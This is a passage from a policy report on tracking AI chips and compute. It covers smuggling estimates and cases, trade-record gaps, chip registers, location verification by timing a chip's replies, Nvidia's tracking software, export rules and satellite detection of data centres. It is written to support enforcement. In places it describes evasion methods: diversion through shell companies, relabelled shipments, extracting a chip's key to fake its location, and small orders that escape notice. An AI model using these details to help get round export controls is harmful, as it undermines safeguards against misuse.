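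Estimates of which country the chips end up in also rely on customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

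Customs records were not designed to trace AI chips. World Trade Atlas, an analysis of global trade data, notes that the standard product codes don't separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, so an analyst must infer how much of a shipment was AI hardware. Some entries are incomplete or false. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes high-value shipments with no recorded weight, insurance or freight cost. A chip may also cross several borders for testing before it reaches a data centre.

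Estimates for China vary a good deal, mostly because they count different things. The broadest comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as those they bought legally or made at home.

| What the estimate covers | Period | China's share | Source |
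|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that ended up in China | 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Large AI clusters in China | 2025 | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| All chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | April 2026 | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

The first two figures are closer than they look, because adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the 5% to between 8% and 9%. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models need, was nearly the same. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within about a factor of ten, because smuggling and renting are so hard to observe.

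### Refusing to supply

When only a few firms can perform a step in chipmaking, a government with authority over them can cut off a whole country's supply. High-bandwidth memory is the clearest example. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion. New American export controls then ended these sales, and memory became the main limit on Huawei's production.

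Firms can also refuse customers for commercial reasons, and in 2026 they often do. CNAS describes reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity. If even Nvidia can't get all the capacity it wants, a new chip designer with no record as a customer has little chance of getting its chips made. The shortage probably also makes sellers of finished chips more selective about buyers, though it raises the price a smuggler can charge.

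### Huawei's separate chain

Concentration in the AI chip industry protects against misuse only while it lasts, and Huawei is doing the most to end it. Its Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. They come from what Epoch calls a separate manufacturing chain, which uses SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, instead of TSMC.

In practice, that chain has relied heavily on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Each 910C contains two dies, so the three million dies McGuire describes would be enough for 1.5 million chips, nearly twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025. He suggests TSMC may have made the dies for nearly all of the Ascend 910 series.

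Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and estimates what memory they will use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, of a type that China can make itself | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smugglers | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Chinese firms are building more memory factories, but Huawei also has trouble with its processors. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, and it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's chips at this level work, against 90% at TSMC.

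Huawei will probably produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share might stay around 1% until 2028. McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls, reaches similar percentages. Epoch and McGuire disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, since Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is the same as McGuire's deliberately high scenario. But even a twofold difference in Huawei's output would leave it far behind Nvidia.

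For misuse, the absolute amount of computing power matters more than these percentages, which compare two competing countries. In theory, 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. Real performance would be lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

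Running a finished model is easier for these chips because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950DT comes with up to 144 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of the 144-gigabyte chips would have the same total memory as the eight B300s that can run Kimi K3, and could read from it at the same speed. Either set would cost about $320,000 at the prices Epoch assumes. The Ascend set would be slower at processing long documents, which takes more arithmetic. Epoch also expects the first 950DTs to have only 96 gigabytes.

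ChinaTalk counts nine Chinese AI chip designers besides Huawei, including units of Alibaba and Baidu. Together they had shipped roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch's sales data leave out. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be far behind Nvidia, but it would equal most of the world's total at the end of 2025.

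Much of the paperwork for those chips would be in China, where American officials couldn't demand to see it. Tracing them would depend on Chinese regulators, who have their own reasons to worry about criminals using AI but may not want to share what they know. Huawei can't currently meet demand at home, so few of its chips are likely to be for sale elsewhere.

### Older chips

Second-hand chips could weaken the concentration sooner. Epoch AI found that the typical leading chip since the V100 of 2017 was last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. The H100 started shipping in late 2022, so it is reaching that age now. It will remain useful much longer for running models, as the 32 H100s running Kimi K3 show. The V100 that Puri used to simulate fraud campaigns was nine years old and cheap on eBay.

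Nvidia sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China. If 1% of them were resold privately, that would be 40,000 chips, enough for 1,250 groups to run Kimi K3 on 32 chips each. Nvidia would have no part in those sales, so its records would list only the first customer.

So far, most owners seem to be keeping these chips because of the shortage. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out. Owners have little reason to sell hardware that still earns so much. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers have often built too much after a shortage, and if they do so again, cheap new chips could lead owners to sell large numbers of old ones.

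It is hard to tell how many retired chips have already been resold. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because rapid growth makes them a small part of the world's computing power. It therefore counts a scrapped chip the same as one stored in a warehouse or sold online to a stranger.

### States and criminal groups

A state that loses access to foreign chips can respond in ways a criminal group can't. China is paying for new factories and training engineers over decades. Its companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls took effect. They also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Controls on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers still slow such a country down because it needs millions of chips and can't get them all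 through middlemen.

A criminal or terrorist group can't build a chip factory, so it has to buy, rent or steal chips. This makes it weaker than a state, but refusals at the top of the supply chain barely affect it because it would never order from TSMC. It would deal with a server company, a reseller, a private owner or a cloud company, and any one of dozens of sellers might accept the order. It could also avoid owning chips, like the attackers who used stolen access keys to run their agents at other people's expense.

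The main protection against these groups is the size of the order they would have to place. Only a handful of suppliers could provide enough chips for a run like Grok 4's. An order for 290 H100s is ordinary for a small cloud company, and a reseller might not ask any questions about an order for 32. Governments set their rules for much larger buyers. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, or 24 times the number needed to run Kimi K3.

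## Tracing chips after they are sold

Nvidia's sales records usually end with its first customer, who may resell the chips. The smuggling of AI chips to China has been the one large real-world test of whether anyone can trace them further. The United States has restricted AI chip exports to China since October 2022, and officials, journalists and researchers have been looking for smuggled chips ever since. The quantities are far larger than a terrorist group would need, which should make the chips easier to find. But reselling them is legal in China, and American investigators have no authority there.

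Smugglers mostly rely on diversion, which means moving legally sold chips to a buyer or country that the export rules forbid. The researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some sellers label their shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

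### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain and then find buyers in China, so Epoch makes a separate estimate from the evidence at each end. For the supply end, it lists alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that clearly failed.

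| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which denies it | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Two Singapore cases worth $390 million together | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Three brokers described in the press | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
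| Three smaller cases | 466 | 147 |

The first two cases make up about 90% of the computing power. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, but the figure for Hao Global comes from a plea deal.

Epoch discounts the listed cases because prosecutors and journalists can be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion arrived. For Megaspeed, it uses a range that starts at zero. It then scales up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This step affects the estimate most, because the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% detection as at 80%. The median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

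To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising online, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of those ranges are roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to 146,000. Its full model, which also covers 2025, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

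Epoch combines the two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. It acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range, so the final estimate looks somewhat more precise than the evidence supports.

CNAS had already estimated how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024, using a model with two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips, and Epoch gives the 90% range for that estimate as roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's own estimate is 169,000, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with CNAS at 103,000 and Epoch at 159,000, because Epoch thinks more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

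The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 starts from CNAS's number for 2024. CNAS did make one rough check of its own, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers claimed a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they may have exaggerated.

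Small buyers can also get smuggled chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the Wall Street Journal found many sellers handling dozens a month. One of Epoch's smaller cases involved a college student with six A100s. Epoch says smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

### Gaps in trade records

Customs data can reveal smuggling when two countries record the same trade differently. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would represent about 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, roughly the average in the Supermicro case.

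Chinese importers have less reason to hide these goods than Malaysian exporters, because the American restrictions are not Chinese law. But gaps between two countries' trade records can also have innocent causes. Countries often record imports by where the goods originated and exports by their next stop, so a server that travels from Malaysia through Hong Kong may look different in the two sets of records. Customs offices may also value the same goods differently. Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. The data don't show which servers contained restricted chips or who bought them.

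Earlier signs of smuggling were even more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Smuggling could explain some of that growth, but Malaysia was also attracting large data centres, and buyers were rushing to buy before the start of an American rule that would have limited sales.

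C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 for individual purchases and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. The total is small partly because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

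C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Companies without the proper credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Of the purchases in these studies, these are the closest in scale to what a criminal group might need, since 56 H100s would be more than enough to run Kimi K3. But C4ADS could find them because public institutions had put them on record, which a private buyer would have no reason to do.

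### How the diversions came to light

In the Supermicro case, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). According to the indictment, the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who sent them to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025.

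Prosecutors say the front company couldn't have stored or used everything it bought. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 80,000 chips would need a site with more than 110 megawatts of power, so a seller could have asked to see the building. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to this customer, but Epoch notes a long gap between the hold and the indictment that made the allegations public.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that the company stopped after failed attempts to inspect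 some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Even so, Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, as Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports. On 3 December 2026 he conceded that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had no proof against Megaspeed. He blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler might be "our customers' customers' customer". The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that four US government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department did not. After about two years, investigators with access to the manufacturer's records have not publicly established where 50,000 chips went.

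| Evidence | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Criminal investigation | 10–11 months from the traced shipments to charges |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Site counts, failed inspections and press reports | About two years, and still unresolved |
| Malaysian trade gap | Comparison of customs records | 9 months to over 2 years |
| Shipments through Asia | Trade data | 9 months to over 3 years |
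| University purchases | Government records | 8–14 months |

The times for the last three rows run from the trade to publication, so officials may have known earlier. In other cases, Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over the true destination of AI servers, and the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

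These delays would be serious if a chip were misused, since one server running Kimi K3 could carry out 1,000 attacks in 40 days. Tracing a chip is more likely to help identify an attacker afterwards than to stop the attack. It can do that quite well because, as Epoch points out, catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals.

Inspection doesn't always help. One broker's order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch nevertheless counts all 2,400 as smuggled.

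More money for enforcement might shorten the delays. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had about $55 million a year to enforce them. CNAS also recommends paying informants. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and require BIS to investigate credible reports within 60 days. The bill still needed House approval. Informants seem well suited to exposing large smuggling schemes, which involve many people who know where the chips are going. A small group with 32 chips has fewer people who could report it.

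### Keeping a register of chips

A register would work much like the one for cars. The maker would enter each chip's serial number, and anyone who sold the chip would have to report the new owner. CNAS proposes a version in which companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CNAS thinks BIS could require this under its existing powers.

Governments have so far moved towards tracking shipments, which is less demanding. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

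New American rules also require monthly reports on some exports to five countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what exporters must include: the companies involved and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers aren't on the list. An official who found an H100 in Shenzhen could look up which companies had received H100s, but couldn't tell from the reports alone which company had received that chip.

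A full register would be more useful against misuse than these reports, because it could cover a private resale between two people in the same country. However, a dishonest seller could fail to report a sale, and the register would keep listing the old owner until somebody checked. Location verification could automate some of those checks.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is a technical check of whether a chip is in or near the place its owner claims. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. The main alternative measures how quickly a chip replies to a message.

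1. A trusted organisation runs a server at a known place, called a landmark.
2. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The time then limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

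> greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by slowing its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and three landmarks time the replies.

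| Landmark | Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Fastest possible reply from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 km | 26 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 4 ms | 400 km | 25 ms |
| Jakarta | 12 ms | 1,200 km | 33 ms |

The chip must be in the area where all three circles overlap, which includes Johor Bahru, Singapore and some nearby Indonesian islands. This rules out China by a wide margin but leaves three possible countries. The reply to Singapore alone would have ruled out China, so the other two landmarks mainly protect against cheating. If a smuggler bribed whoever runs the Singapore server, the times from Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta would still show that the chip wasn't in Shenzhen.

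If the company moved the chip to Shenzhen, its reply would reach Singapore at least 26 milliseconds after the request was sent. Leaving an ordinary computer in Johor Bahru to relay the messages wouldn't help, because each reply would still need a signature from the chip in Shenzhen. The company could disconnect the chip from the internet, but then the landmarks would get no reply. A missing reply might also mean that the chip is broken or still in its box, so someone would have to go and look.

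The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would need to reply to a local landmark within about 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it hadn't crossed the border. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also defeat the check by putting the key in a computer at the approved site. That would take considerable skill, and probably isn't worth doing for a few chips.

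Even when the check works perfectly, it can't show who is using a chip or for what. For example, a customer in Shenzhen can rent a chip that stays in Johor Bahru, and a criminal group in Johor Bahru could run Kimi K3 on 32 H100s and pass every check.

A regulator could learn more about a chip's use if the chip counted its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. The H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults and aren't secure against tampering. A count also wouldn't show what the operations were for.

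### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can support some of these checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in late 2025, began mainly as a tool for managing data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program that customers install on their servers reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates the chips' locations from this data and from network delays.

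The program works with the H100 and two later generations, but it provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the later two. The limit seems to be more in the software than in the chip, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. The lack of proof for the H100 leaves a gap for misuse, since older chips are the most likely to pass through several owners.

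Nvidia first required the software from cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, it said it would also require the software at some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. These companies will use it to show American officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

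The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse.

The software also depends on the customer's cooperation. A cloud company that wants to keep selling AI services has good reason to leave it running, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment does not. Nvidia might still notice if the chips never sent it any data. To catch such buyers, the American government has reportedly hidden physical trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

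### Changes to the export rules

American rules on chip exports changed several times in 2025 and 2026, sometimes in opposite directions. In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits. It relaxed the requirement in July. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally in the three months between. Tighter controls can therefore increase demand for smuggling, though they may still reduce the total number of chips reaching China.

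In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to some of their affiliates. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. Applying such a rule requires good information about who owns a buyer, which can be hard to get. For example, C4ADS describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China.

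The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China legally. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but from January 2026 they judged each application on its merits. The rule capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen people who used the chips remotely. Nvidia later stopped these sales.

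The restrictions on South-East Asia took much longer. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft in mid-2025, but BIS did not release the rule until 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if they file the monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that most exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence.

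The same rule sets the limit mentioned above on data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the government will presume that the exporter knows about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives sellers a reason to ask questions they could previously avoid.

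A licence requirement lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave, which could help with a buyer like the front company in the Supermicro case. It helps less once the chips have arrived. Smugglers may also move to countries other than the five on the list, and C4ADS found shipments through two of these, India and Vietnam.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that congressional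 leaders had agreed to keep it in the final bill. Congress still had to vote, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

According to Eastland, the Act would make the Commerce Department require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for exported AI chips to prevent their diversion. Either would meet the requirement, but a timed reply from every chip would be much harder to evade than a list that a customer fills in. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, a rule that might have brought the doubts about Megaspeed to officials sooner.

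The requirement would cover only chips that leave the United States, so it would not help trace a criminal group that bought 32 H100s from an American reseller and ran them in an American warehouse.

### Cost, privacy and back doors

The chip industry opposed the Act at first. In July 2025, trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they were technically possible. The original text gave companies 180 days to comply, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters say the necessary key is already in Nvidia's processors, so a software update could be enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, thinks this might take as little as six months. Nvidia has since decided to require its own tracking software, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

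The cost looks small. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million for the update, plus about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about 60 cents to $3 for each of the 4 million chips of the H100's generation that Nvidia sold outside China. These figures leave out the inspectors who would have to follow up missing replies, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

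A timed reply reveals only a chip's rough location and nothing about the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition and inventory of a customer's machines, and sends the data to Nvidia. Customers can inspect the open-source program to see what it sends, but they have to trust Nvidia about what happens to the data afterwards. Some foreign companies may not want an American supplier to have it.

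Chinese officials have also asked whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Nvidia says they don't, and that back doors and remote "kill switches" would be dangerous. Location verification needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number and can't receive shutdown commands. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that an update to the chip's internal software does nothing else, so independent inspection of that software would be better than relying on the manufacturer's word.

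Nvidia worries that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from someone else, most likely Huawei. For now, few could do so, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. If that changes, buyers will be able to avoid tracking, whether they distrust it or want to hide what they are doing.

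## Detecting data centres from outside

Someone who avoids registers and location checks still has to put the chips in a building, power them and cool them. Nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat. The 145,000 H100s needed for a run like Grok 4's would continuously give off about 200 megawatts of heat, and the cooling equipment this requires is visible from space.

### What a large site can't hide

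Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. The second is a row of backup generators along the building, mostly diesel, which may have exhaust stacks. The third, normally present, is a substation that connects the site to high-voltage power lines. In the United States the substation looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

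Construction is visible too. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images that are blurry but good enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Builders were clearing land there in February 2025, and the first chips were running by about October, so anyone watching had roughly eight months' warning. By contrast, the trade data on smuggled chips became public at least nine months after the trades.

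Public documents can also reveal data centres. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications include blueprints. Local governments publish many of these documents online, but practice varies a lot between countries and between counties. Permits can also understate what is on site. The original permit for xAI's Colossus 1 covered 15 gas turbines, but Cleanview, which tracks power and data-centre projects, reports that aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak.

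Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centres "costly to conceal" and gives the example of Iranian drones that damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026. But Amazon had not been trying to hide those sites, so the attack is weak evidence of how hard a secret site would be to find.

### From fans to chips

Epoch's analysts estimate a site's computing power in several steps.

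1. They find a candidate site through news, permits, social media or another site nearby. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings, which matched an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. They buy sharp images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans.
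3. They estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The model behind this comes from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
4. They convert cooling into IT power, the electricity used by the servers and network.
5. They divide the IT power by the power needed per chip.
6. They convert the chips to H100-equivalents using their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the format that Epoch believes most frontier training uses.

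Steps 4 and 5 come down to two formulas:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

> chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch calculates the site's total power draw by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

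A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on step 3. The model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the building's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Judging by the product specifications, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts is a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts. Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same comparison figures, so errors at new sites may be larger.

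Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work.

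Epoch compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

### Colossus 2

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* gives a count of 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 121 in September. Both put the capacity at about 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis calculated that this was enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the owner later gave the same number in a filing to investors. The match is impressive, but Musk had already been posting about the site, and his posts may have influenced the estimate.

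The power supply was harder to find because SemiAnalysis could see no substation or turbines in its picture. The turbines were across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and power lines carried the electricity to Memphis. An analyst who required all three of the usual features to be in one place could have ruled the site out.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch's satellite image suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling. Outside observers can therefore detect a large exaggeration, and the same method should detect when an owner declares far less than he has built.

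By mid-June the site had grown to an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. This figure comes mainly from the investor filing, not the images. The filing describes three phases, with about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts for servers. Epoch adds these to get 830 megawatts, then adds 14% for other IT equipment. From the images, it calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough turbine power for about 900, and concluded that the third phase was finished. The filing also gives a total of about 440,000 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.11 million H100s altogether.

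An estimate from images alone would have been about 10% lower, which is still very good. But the images wouldn't have shown which chips were inside, and an owner with something to hide wouldn't describe the chips to investors.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

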